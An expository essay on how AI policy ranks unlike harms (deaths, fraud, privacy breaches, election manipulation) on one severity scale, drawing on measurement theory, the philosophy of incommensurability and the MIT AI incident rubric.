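# Ranking different kinds of AI harm on one severity scale

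## What a severity scale is and how AI policy uses one

A severity scale is an ordered list of levels for recording how bad a harm is. A typical scale has four or five levels, with names such as negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Product-safety regulators use severity scales to grade injuries, and nuclear agencies use them to grade accidents. In recent years, governments, AI companies and research groups have written severity scales for the harms that AI systems cause or might cause.

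The AI scales are meant to cover many more kinds of harm than an injury scale does. The *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), describes a European scheme with four categories of injury, ranging from harm that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death. The category depends on factors such as whether the victim can recover. People may disagree about where a broken wrist belongs, but they are comparing it only with other injuries. A general AI scale has to place a death, a stolen pension, a leaked medical file and a deceitful election campaign on the same short list.

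### Harm, hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to recommend drug doses, and the software sometimes misreads a patient's weight. This fault is a hazard, which *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write technical standards, defines as a "potential source of harm". If a patient takes an overdose and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Severity is how bad the illness is. Likelihood is how probable the illness is, which depends on how many patients the software serves, how often it misreads a weight, and whether a pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time. Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity. The EU's AI Act adopts this definition almost word for word, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

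A severity scale grades how bad a harm would be if it happened, so a fatal overdose gets the same grade however unlikely it is. Likelihood is assessed in a separate step.

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for an event in which harm occurs. They call an event that could plausibly have led to harm, such as a near miss, an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts near misses as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate.

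"Harm" is harder to define. ISO/IEC's guide limits it to injury or damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. A leak of medical records doesn't count unless it leads to one of these, and neither does a campaign that deceives voters. AI policy mostly uses a wider definition. Under the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the AI Act, harm may be "material or immaterial" and may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University likewise separates tangible harm, which observers can verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no physical effect. It adds that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. The wider definition therefore includes the harms that are hardest to detect, so a scale that covers them will have weaker evidence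 for some harms than for others.

Perset and Aranda sort all AI harms into four classes: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. They put disinformation under rights and financial loss under property. Damage to an election counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and may count as harm to communities elsewhere.

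Definitions of severity are usually short. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI risks, defines it as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the magnitude measures. Perset and Aranda list severity as one of eleven dimensions of harm, alongside others such as reversibility, geographic scale and duration. Anyone who writes a scale has to decide which of these other dimensions should raise a harm's level and which should stay separate.

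Their own example of severity levels starts with inconsequential hazards and rises through property damage, harm to health and effects on critical infrastructure to human deaths. They offer it only in passing, but it ranks kinds of harm rather than amounts. Anyone who adopted the list literally would have to accept that no loss of property, however large, is as severe as an injury.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

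Most scales number their levels, and people then tend to do arithmetic with the numbers. Whether the results mean anything depends on the type of scale. The standard classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens proposed to call any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule "measurement", and then to ask which calculations are meaningful under that rule.

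A nominal scale uses numbers only as names, like the numbers on football shirts. One can count how many players wear each number and find the most common number, but the sum of two shirt numbers is meaningless.

An ordinal scale shows only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. The median (the middle case when all are put in order) is meaningful on such a scale, but subtraction and averages are unreliable because the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10.

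On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the steps are equal. Differences and averages are therefore meaningful, but ratios are not, because the zero point is a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, something at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as something at 30.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length is one, and "twice as long" makes sense in metres or in inches.

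Stevens also distinguished the types of scale by changing their numbers and checking what stays the same. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. If replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 changes a conclusion, that conclusion came from the choice of numbers and not from the facts.

A severity scale is ordinal, meaning it only ranks harms, unless its makers define the distances between its levels. A few scales do this, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. It has seven levels, and the agency intends each to be about ten times as severe as the one below. AI scales generally have no such rule, but people still average their ratings.

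*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a five-level severity scale to survey 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over five years. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among the levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the researchers calculated a mean from the answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between AI developers or states, scored 3.49, just above "power centralization" at 3.47. But the experts put a larger share of their points on "catastrophic" for power centralization (18.0 per cent) than for competitive dynamics (16.6 per cent).

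Now relabel the top level 10 instead of 5 and leave the other four alone. The order of the levels is the same as before. Each mean rises by five times the share of points on the top level:

- competitive dynamics: 3.49 + 5 × 0.166 = 4.32
- power centralization: 3.47 + 5 × 0.180 = 4.37

The two risks have changed places. The gap between them was tiny and the figures are very uncertain, so their original order meant little. But the exercise shows that the published means rely on the assumption that the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" is the same size as every other step. That is hard to believe, because "catastrophic" on this scale begins at more than a million deaths.

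There is a case for sometimes averaging ordinal data. Stevens conceded that doing so often leads to useful results, and did not want to outlaw it. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, goes further and argues that Stevens's four types of scale are too coarse. For example, a researcher may know that no step on a scale is three or more times as large as any other. This is less than knowing that the steps are equal, but more than knowing only their order, and it rules out many of the possible relabellings. Some comparisons of averages then hold under all the relabellings that remain. Other comparisons hold under every relabelling. Group A's average is always higher than group B's if A has at least as large a share of its cases at or above each level as B does, and a larger share for at least one level.

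This correction seems fair, but it helps only people who have some evidence about the size of the steps. For a scale that mixes deaths, money and privacy, that evidence would have to include how much worse one kind of harm is than another.

### Three uses in AI policy

People who write about AI use severity scales for at least three jobs.

One use of a severity scale is to sort incidents after they happen. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm, based on reports in the AI Incident Database.

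Another use of a severity scale is to trigger a report or a safeguard. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, as setting one threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. AI companies' safety frameworks do something similar when they tie stronger safeguards to a model's capabilities. The trigger in the EU's AI Act is a "serious incident", and its scale has only two levels, serious and not serious. Serious incidents include a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

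The remaining use of a severity scale is to set priorities among risks, most of which have not yet caused the worst harm they could. Saeri and colleagues conducted their survey for this purpose. Their term "mean severity" is slightly confusing, because an average over possible outcomes already accounts for how likely each outcome is.

These uses have different requirements. Sorting mainly requires that different raters give the same incident the same level. The levels only need to be in order, since the output is mostly a count of incidents at each one. A trigger needs only one threshold, but it has to be in the right place, and the company has to be able to tell quickly whether an event crosses it. That can be impossible if the test is confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a developer who sees a model help someone with a biological or chemical weapon but can't see what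 the person does next. Setting priorities requires the most information from the numbers. An agency with one budget wants to know whether moving one risk from level 4 to level 3 does more good than moving another from 3 to 2, which can't be determined from an ordinal scale.

A scale that works for one purpose may fail for another. MIT warns that its scale rates single incidents and misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. That gap is tolerable in a record of incidents, but a government that set its priorities from the same counts would overlook unemployment.

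Gomez and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their own trigger on ten incidents. It included a five-level scale that rated each kind of harm separately, with the threshold set at level 4. Two of the incidents were the mass production of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm to people who talk with chatbots. Regulators had treated both as severe. Scored against the scale's numerical descriptions, both reached level 3 on several kinds of harm and level 4 on none, partly because the descriptions did not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. These scores would be usable in a database, but they would not have activated the trigger.

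The IAEA's nuclear scale exists to explain events to the public. The agency tells its members not to use it to trigger emergency action or to compare the safety of different plants or countries.

### Four incidents to rank

The following incidents are invented. An AI system contributed to each one to the same degree, and investigators agree on the facts, so only the harm differs.

- V (violence): an attacker kills two people.
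- F (fraud): 40,000 people lose 60 million dollars in total.
- P (privacy): a breach exposes the identifiable health records of 900,000 people.
- M (manipulation): a targeted campaign deceives 300,000 voters.

Which is worst, and how do the others rank? It is worth ranking them before reading on, even reluctantly.

Simple counts do not help much, because different counts rank the incidents differently. V is the only incident with deaths. F is the only one with a known financial loss, which averages 1,500 dollars a person, though some victims may barely notice the loss while others lose their savings. P involves the most people, but many of them may never hear of the breach or suffer any harm they can trace to it. It is unclear whom to count in M. If the campaign changed the result of an election, the harm extends to millions of people who never saw the campaign. If it changed nothing, the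 harm may only be that someone lied to 300,000 people about a matter that was theirs to decide.

Suppose one reader puts V first and another puts P first. Some of their disagreement may be about consequences, such as how often thieves use stolen health records, and research could narrow it. But they might agree on every consequence and still rank the two differently. In that case, there might be a fact about which incident is worse that one of them has missed. The right ranking might instead depend on what the people affected, or most of the public, would say. Or the only thing to get right might be choosing an order that suits the job and keeping to it.

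Any ranking of the four must first compare deaths, dollars, exposed records and deceived voters, which have no common unit of measurement. Philosophers call such things incommensurable, and they disagree about whether, or when, people can still rank them.

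## Deciding whether unlike harms can be ranked at all

"Incommensurable" was a term in geometry before ethics. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the idea to the Pythagoreans, Greek philosophers who hoped to explain the world by whole numbers and their ratios. But they found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is visibly longer, yet no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both.

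Two harms can lack a common unit of measurement and still be ranked. Incomparability is a stronger condition, met when neither harm is worse than the other and they are not equally bad. Philosophers use these terms inconsistently. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) defines incommensurable items as ones that "lack a common measure", but others use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for the stronger condition.

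The four incidents are the killings (V), the fraud (F), the breach of health records (P) and the deceitful campaign (M). It is not obvious whether any two of them are incomparable.

### What a full ranking requires

A ranking of harms needs only one relation, "at least as bad as", and that relation has to meet two conditions.

- Completeness: for any two harms X and Y, either X is at least as bad as Y, or Y is at least as bad as X. If both are true, they are equally bad.
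- Transitivity: if X is at least as bad as Y, and Y is at least as bad as Z, then X is at least as bad as Z.

Neither condition requires a unit of harm. Anyone whose judgments meet both can sort a list of incidents by comparing them two at a time. Suppose a reader judges incident V worse than P, P worse than F, and F worse than M. The other three of the six possible comparisons follow by transitivity, so the reader can number the incidents from 4 (V) down to 1 (M) on an ordinal scale.

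If the same reader also judged M worse than V, transitivity would fail, because the judgments would run in a circle with no incident ranked worst. If completeness fails, at least one pair of incidents has no order. A severity scale can't show that, because it has to put P above F, below F or level with it.

### The small-improvement argument

Completeness is the more doubtful condition, because of what Chang named the small-improvement argument. Suppose a reader has thought hard about P and F and can't say that either is worse. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally bad. The argument tests that conclusion by changing one of them slightly. (The usual version makes an option better. With harms it is easier to make one worse.)

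1. P is not worse than F, and F is not worse than P.
2. Let F+ be the same fraud, except that each of the 40,000 victims loses another ten dollars. The total rises from 60 million dollars to 60.4 million. F+ is worse than F.
3. F+ is not worse than P.
4. If P and F were equally bad, anything worse than F would also be worse than P. F+ would then be worse than P, which step 3 denies.
5. So P and F are not equally bad. Since neither is worse, completeness fails for this pair.

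Step 3 is plausible because few people who are unsure whether exposing 900,000 health records is worse than a loss of 60 million dollars would become sure if the loss grew by ten dollars a victim. If the two harms were equally severe, that increase would break the tie. For example, if two frauds each took 60 million dollars from 40,000 similar people, taking another ten dollars from each victim of one fraud would make that fraud worse.

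The philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument using careers. A life as a lawyer may seem neither better nor worse than a life as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Duncan Luce published an earlier version, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The conclusion follows if steps 1 and 3 are true, but all anyone can report is that they seem true. Philosophers explain this in four main ways.

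### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz accepts the steps as stated. In his view, the breach and the fraud are incomparable because they damage different things that matter for different reasons, and nothing further settles how they compare. Andersson and Herlitz add that anyone who thinks every pair of unlike values has an exact order needs to argue for it. They also doubt that ignorance explains hard cases like these, since studying the options longer or asking an expert doesn't seem to help.

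Chang thinks Raz has overlooked a way of comparing things. A fraud in which one person loses 1,500 dollars is clearly less bad than P, so the two are comparable. Adding victims one at a time, each losing 1,500 dollars, turns this fraud into F once there are 40,000 of them. Chang assumes that such a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, F is comparable with P after all. But F is neither worse than P, nor less bad, nor equally bad, so a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

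That argument resembles an old puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains ever will. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument likewise gets its force illegitimately, from the vagueness of "is comparable with". The objection seems serious, and it leaves parity as a possible but unproven description of P and F.

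John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, explains the hard cases by vagueness. "Worse", like "bald", has borderline cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the meaning of "worse" leaves open whether one exposed record is as bad as a loss of 40 dollars, 100 dollars or anything in between. At 40 dollars a record, P is as bad as a loss of 36 million dollars, so F is worse. At 100 dollars, P is as bad as a loss of 90 million, so P is worse. Each way of making the word precise gives a complete ranking, but the rankings disagree, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that P is worse.

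This also explains why an extra ten dollars per victim doesn't settle which harm is worse. P and F tie at a rate of about $66.67 per record, and P and F+ tie at about $67.11. Making the fraud slightly larger changes the answer only for rates between those two figures. The case for ranking F+ as worse than P is therefore slightly stronger than the case for ranking F as worse than P, which seems right.

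Broome once defended the vagueness view with a general principle about comparisons, the "collapsing principle", but now accepts that the principle has counterexamples. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the view without relying on that principle.

The remaining explanation is ignorance, which Andersson and Herlitz associate with Donald Regan. On this view, P and F have an exact order, but we don't know it. If someone's estimate of how bad P is could be wrong by the equivalent of 30 million dollars, a change of 400,000 dollars won't let them rank the two confidently. One argument for this view generalises from length. Of any two things that have a length, one is at least as long as the other, and some philosophers hold that every comparative works this way. Broome's own example suggests that some do not, since it is hard to say whether a reddish orange is redder than a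 reddish purple, even with both colours in full view.

Defenders of the other three views can also ask what would make $66.80 per record the true figure rather than $66.90. Defenders of the ignorance view can answer that a fact may exist even if we don't know what makes it true. That answer is hard to refute, but it gives a committee no way to find the figure.

Chang has a different objection to explaining hard comparisons by vagueness. We can fully settle a borderline case of "bald" by deciding how to use the word. But if a teacher can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, declaring one the winner leaves the question open. Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute this to anxiety about high stakes, or to knowing that others might have decided differently. Chang replies that the question stays open even for a confident teacher with nothing at stake.

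Broome's reply to Raz and Chang concerns choices made one after another. Suppose an agency can't prevent everything, and on Monday it must let either P or F happen. It chooses to let P happen. On Tuesday, before anything has happened, F is no longer an option, but the agency can swap P for F+, and it does. It ends up with F+ when it could have had F, which is less bad. If P is neither worse nor less bad than either fraud, the agency made no mistake on either day.

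On the vagueness view, the agency definitely made a mistake. Monday's choice was right only if a record is worth at most $66.67, and Tuesday's only if it is worth at least $67.11, so no rate makes both right. But there may be no fact about which choice was wrong. Someone who blames ignorance rather than vagueness would agree that the agency made a mistake, but would say there is a fact about which choice it was.

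Chang accepts that people can end up worse off in this way, but thinks this is sometimes rational because hard cases give people room to change direction in life. That argument is persuasive for someone who gives up law for music, but less so for a public agency, because the victims of F+ gain nothing from the agency's freedom to change its mind.

Under any of the four views, a committee can't determine the order of P and F from the facts of the two incidents. The views differ on what the committee is doing if it ranks them anyway. If the problem is ignorance, it is making a guess that could be wrong. If the problem is vagueness, it is making the word "worse" more precise. If the harms are on a par or incomparable, it is making a choice that the reasons allow but don't require. Under all four views, the committee should avoid the agency's mistake by applying the same rule on Tuesday as on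 Monday.

### When "roughly as bad" decides the level

When people who write severity scales put two harms at the same level, they usually mean that the harms are roughly, not exactly, as bad as each other. But "roughly as bad as" is not transitive, so a chain of such judgments can lead to an absurd conclusion.

We keep the invented range of 40 to 100 dollars a record and call a breach and a fraud roughly equally bad when the fraud's loss falls within the breach's range. Each breach below then matches both frauds in its row.

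| Records exposed | Range of matching losses | Two matching frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | $36 million to $90 million | $40 million and $85 million |
| 2 million | $80 million to $200 million | $85 million and $190 million |
| 4.5 million | $180 million to $450 million | $190 million and $430 million |
| 10 million | $400 million to $1 billion | $430 million and $950 million |

Suppose a committee decides that harms which are roughly equally bad must share a level. The 40-million-dollar fraud must then share a level with the smallest breach, that breach with the 85-million-dollar fraud, that fraud with the next breach, and so on. After eight steps, a loss of 40 million dollars shares a level with a loss of 950 million, almost 24 times as large. Larger breaches would extend the chain further.

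The committee can break the chain by drawing a boundary, for example, by rating frauds of 100 million dollars or more as level 4 and smaller ones as level 3. A fraud of 99.9 million dollars is then a level below a fraud of 100 million, although they hardly differ. Any scale with levels separates some nearly identical cases, even one that covers only fraud.

Assigning unlike harms to levels is also difficult. The breach of 2 million records is roughly as bad as an $85 million fraud, which is level 3, but also roughly as bad as a $190 million fraud, which is level 4. Whichever of these levels the committee gives the breach, a fraud that is roughly as bad will be at the other. To place the breach by rule, the committee needs a single dollar rate per record instead of a range, and choosing that rate is a value judgment. At $45 a record, the breach equals a $90 million loss and is level 3, while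 at $60 it equals a $120 million loss and is level 4.

A defender of levels might say that the harms themselves are coarse. Nien-hê Hsieh has suggested, as Andersson and Herlitz report, that values may be "clumpy", so that things fall into groups but have no finer order. Levels would then represent severity accurately. Fraud doesn't seem to fit this account, because F+ is worse than F by a known amount, and any scale wide enough to cover both fraud and killing will put F and F+ at the same level.

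### Harms that people refuse to trade

Even when people can compare two harms, they sometimes think it would be wrong to do so. Raz gives the example of someone offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz argues that this is because part of being a companion to someone is refusing to see time with them as exchangeable for money. This is called constitutive incommensurability, because the refusal to compare is part of what constitutes the relationship.

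On Raz's view, a person who takes the money instead of companionship shows that they are not capable of that kind of companionship, not that they have misjudged which is worth more. Raz does not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum. That would be an extreme form of ranking that James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Perset and Aranda's example of severity levels, in which no loss of property is as severe as an injury, has this form.

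In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Chang objects that this view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The objection matters for a public scale because the people such a scale covers don't share all their conventions. A regulator may also have to compare harms that it would be wrong for the victim's friend or relative to compare.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that a comparison of overall value means something only if it serves a practical purpose. A complete ranking of all works of art would serve none, so there is no correct one. She also argues that some goods play such different roles that comparing them directly makes no sense. In her view, someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what they owe to each person rather than which of the two is worth more.

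Chang answers that people sometimes need comparisons that Anderson thinks pointless. For example, if an agency has a queue of incidents and a small staff, ranking them would have a purpose by Anderson's own test. But Anderson's point about obligations still applies. The people in P may have a claim against whoever held their records, regardless of how their harm compares with F, and an assessment of rights would cover that claim directly.

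In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), Cass Sunstein argued that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees, and that a single measure can misdescribe what they care about. Laws also express how a society values something. A ban on selling votes, for example, expresses the view that a vote is not the kind of thing that has a price. A severity scale can likewise express how harms are valued, even if its designers meant it only for sorting reports.

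Psychologists have measured how strongly people react to trading something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls this a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, students from political groups in the United States judged routine deals, such as paying for food or house cleaning, and taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt a child. Their average moral outrage, on an index from 1 to 7, was 2.68 for the routine deals and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians were barely annoyed by either, so people don't all agree on what is taboo.

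Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of an official who ranks harms. The researchers gave 228 people a story about a hospital director and a five-year-old, Johnny, who needed a new liver. In half the versions, the director could spend a million dollars on saving Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the rest, the director had one liver and could save either Johnny or another boy. The researchers also varied whether the director saved Johnny and whether the decision was quick and easy or slow and difficult.

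When the director had to choose between Johnny and the money, average outrage was 2.45 if the director saved Johnny and 5.41 if not. When the choice was between two boys, outrage was moderate either way (3.72 if the director saved Johnny and 3.81 if the director saved the other boy).

Long thought had opposite effects in the two situations. It made the director look better when choosing between the boys, with outrage of 3.18 after a slow decision and 4.37 after a quick one. It made the director look worse when money was involved, with 4.48 after a slow decision and 3.23 after a quick one. Even a director who saved Johnny drew more outrage for having agonised over it first. (The stories changed speed and difficulty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.)

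These results don't show that lives and money are incomparable. The participants seem to have firmly ranked saving Johnny well above the hospital's other needs, and to have resented any sign that the director doubted this. Those needs included better equipment and higher pay to attract talented doctors, which might also save lives. Tetlock and colleagues note that what a community says about its sacred values may differ from what its members do.

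For people who write severity scales, the finding matters mainly when they publish. A table that lists deaths alongside dollar losses will offend some readers however carefully the figures were chosen, and explaining how long the choice took will offend them more. Lawmakers still make such comparisons, as California did with the threshold in SB 53.

### Does a choice reveal a ranking?

Economists answer these doubts by pointing to budgets. A government that spends its last million on preventing fraud could have spent it on protecting health records, so it has put one harm ahead of the other even if its officials call the two incomparable. On this view, every budget reveals a ranking, so people should make the ranking openly.

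The officials' spending is a good argument for openness, but a weaker argument that they compared the harms. They may have chosen fraud because it was cheaper to prevent, because a statute required it, or because last year's budget did the same. They may have thought the harms equally bad and tossed a coin, or been unable to compare them and picked one because they ran out of time. The spending would be the same in each case, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

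Experiments that force people to choose have the same limitation, and some economists have tried to remove it. The experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) gave people 75 choices between lotteries and let them answer "I'm not choosing now" at a small cost. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design in which people who are indifferent between the options can select all of them and receive one at random, with no loss of pay. This helps to distinguish them from people who can't compare the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews a related proposal to treat willingness to pay for a delay as a sign that someone can't compare the options. Officials seldom have any of these alternatives when they set budgets.

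A long series of choices is better evidence than a single choice, because it can be checked for consistency. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 1,745 people judged how a country should end a war. In one version, the country could spare all civilians and lose four million soldiers, sacrifice one million civilians and lose two million soldiers, or sacrifice two million civilians and lose no soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged them again after a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

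About 71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once. The researchers looked for contradictions, which were sets of answers implying that one outcome was both at least as right as another and less right than it. Depending on the wording, between 71 and 78 per cent of participants never contradicted themselves, while simulated people who answered at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times. Some of the real participants always picked the same extreme, which makes consistency easy, but even among those who compromised, about six in ten had no contradictions.

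The psychologist Joshua Greene responded that his theory, which the study criticised, doesn't rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still can't explain compromises as consistent as these.

This is good evidence that people can trade one grave harm against another in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence about V, F, P and M, because civilian and soldier deaths, though different, are counted in the same unit, and because the participants could not decline to answer.

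Consistency is also a matter of degree. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets with uncertain payoffs. Only 20 made choices that fitted a single ranking exactly, but most of the others came close. For at least two-thirds of the whole group, shrinking the budgets by less than a tenth would have removed every contradiction. Whether such people have a ranking depends on how much error one allows.

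How people are asked to compare options can also change how they rank them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes work by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two ways of eliciting a preference. In the first, people choose between two options, such as two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. In the second, called matching, they say what value of one feature would make the options equally good. The two methods give systematically different orders. If people already had a ranking, both methods should produce it.

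So choosing an option doesn't prove that anyone compared it with the others. A choice might still need the support of a comparison to be justified, as Chang thinks. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no other option is better than the chosen one. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that even someone who shares Chang's general outlook can accept that choices between incomparable options can be justified. Raz goes further and holds that good reasons for an option can justify choosing it without any comparison. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang replies that Raz has treated practical reasoning in general as if it were a more restricted field, such as law. But writing a severity scale for regulators is work in such a field, so Raz's view may be most plausible there.

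Suppose officials are sure that one fraud, F+, is worse than another, F, but can't rank a third harm, P, against either. Leaving ties aside, three complete and transitive rankings are consistent with that judgment, with P at the top, at the bottom or between the two frauds. A budget might show which ranking the officials adopted, but it wouldn't show that the other two were mistaken.

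## Writing the levels and matching them across kinds of harm

A scale that ranks different kinds of harm needs an anchor for each level of each kind. An anchor is a description or number that defines the level, such as "1 to 99 deaths" for level 3 of physical harm. A scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm therefore needs fifty anchors.

Within one kind of harm, each anchor has to be worse than the one below it, which mostly takes careful drafting. If people will use the levels to compare kinds of harm, each anchor also has to be about as bad as the anchors for other kinds of harm at the same level. The writers then have to decide, for example, how large a theft is as bad as a death.

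### Numbers, words and the UN's three attributes

An anchor for a severity level can be a numeric range, such as a loss of 1 million to 100 million dollars, or a verbal description, such as "systematic voter suppression". Two raters who agree that a fraud cost 60 million dollars will give it the same numeric level. With a verbal anchor, they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "systematic" applies. But a numeric anchor is useless if nobody can find the number, and it doesn't capture any other aspect of the harm.

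The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, help show what an anchor leaves out. Under their commentary, companies should judge the severity of a human rights harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". "Scale" means how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it, so "gravity" is a less confusing word when discussing severity scales. Scope is how many people suffer the harm. Irremediable character concerns whether anyone can restore the victims to a position at least as good as before.

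The four incidents rank differently on each of the three attributes. The killings (V) are the gravest and can't be undone, but they have only two direct victims. The fraud (F) has 40,000 victims, all of whom could in principle be repaid. The breach (P) has 900,000 victims. Their exposed health records can't be made secret again, though better safeguards may limit what thieves can do with them. The campaign (M) deceived 300,000 voters. A correction might reach many of them, but states seldom rerun elections.

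The principles have no formula for combining gravity, scope and irremediability. According to the UN's guide to them, one of the three can be enough to make a harm severe. The principles also require a less demanding measure of severity than a public scale does, because a company only has to compare the harms it is involved in and deal with the worst first.

Numbers are still a good check on an anchor. A death toll measures scope at a fixed gravity, since everyone counted has died. A count of people whose data leaked also measures scope, but not how serious the harm was to each person. A sum of money mixes scope and gravity, because a loss of $60 million could mean $1,500 from each of 40,000 people or $1.5 million from each of 40.

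### How a list of harms became a severity scale

MIT researchers use a rubric with both numeric and verbal anchors. It grew out of work at the Georgetown research centre CSET that focused mainly on identifying harms.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, built CSET's framework from about 100 incidents that CSET staff had annotated. The framework mainly helps people decide whether an AI harm occurred and of what kind. In the version for the AI Incident Database, even scraped skin counts as a physical injury. An older taxonomy, on the database's *CSETv0* page, had a field for the overall severity of harm, but Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to future work. They said research on how to measure them was continuing, particularly for intangible harms.

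Their experience suggests why that was hard. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people might call that a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which would make it a harm.

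In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added severity levels with "quantifiable criteria" to ten categories of harm from CSET's work, then had a language model apply the scale to the AI Incident Database. The model first summarises each incident and makes a structured list of the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings.

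Preliminary spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. These differences were more common in the categories with verbal criteria, perhaps because words leave more to the rater's judgement than numbers do, though spot checks are weak evidence.

Two later projects, an expert survey by Saeri and colleagues and the current MIT AI Incident Tracker, use descendants of this scale. The research group MIT FutureTech published the survey's full rubric. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?* page. Three of its 13 categories are additions, listed on its *Harm Taxonomy* page as psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The company Arcola AI now runs the language model that rates the incidents. Its ratings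 match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

These are four of the ten columns in the survey's rubric, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact, or minor violations |
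| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | Small-scale casualties (1–99) | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression; undermining of democratic institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million) | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Breakdown of democratic institutions; authoritarian takeover |
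| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, and human and civil rights.

### Scoring the four incidents

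V's two deaths, F's 60 million dollars and P's 900,000 people are all level 3. M, which is election interference, is level 2, or "minor".

V, F and P are all at level 3, but they are very different distances from level 4. P would reach level 4 if the breach exposed another 100,001 people, F if the victims lost another 40 million dollars, and V if another 98 people died. By the rubric's anchors, V is much the furthest from being severe, but a reader who sees only the levels can't tell that.

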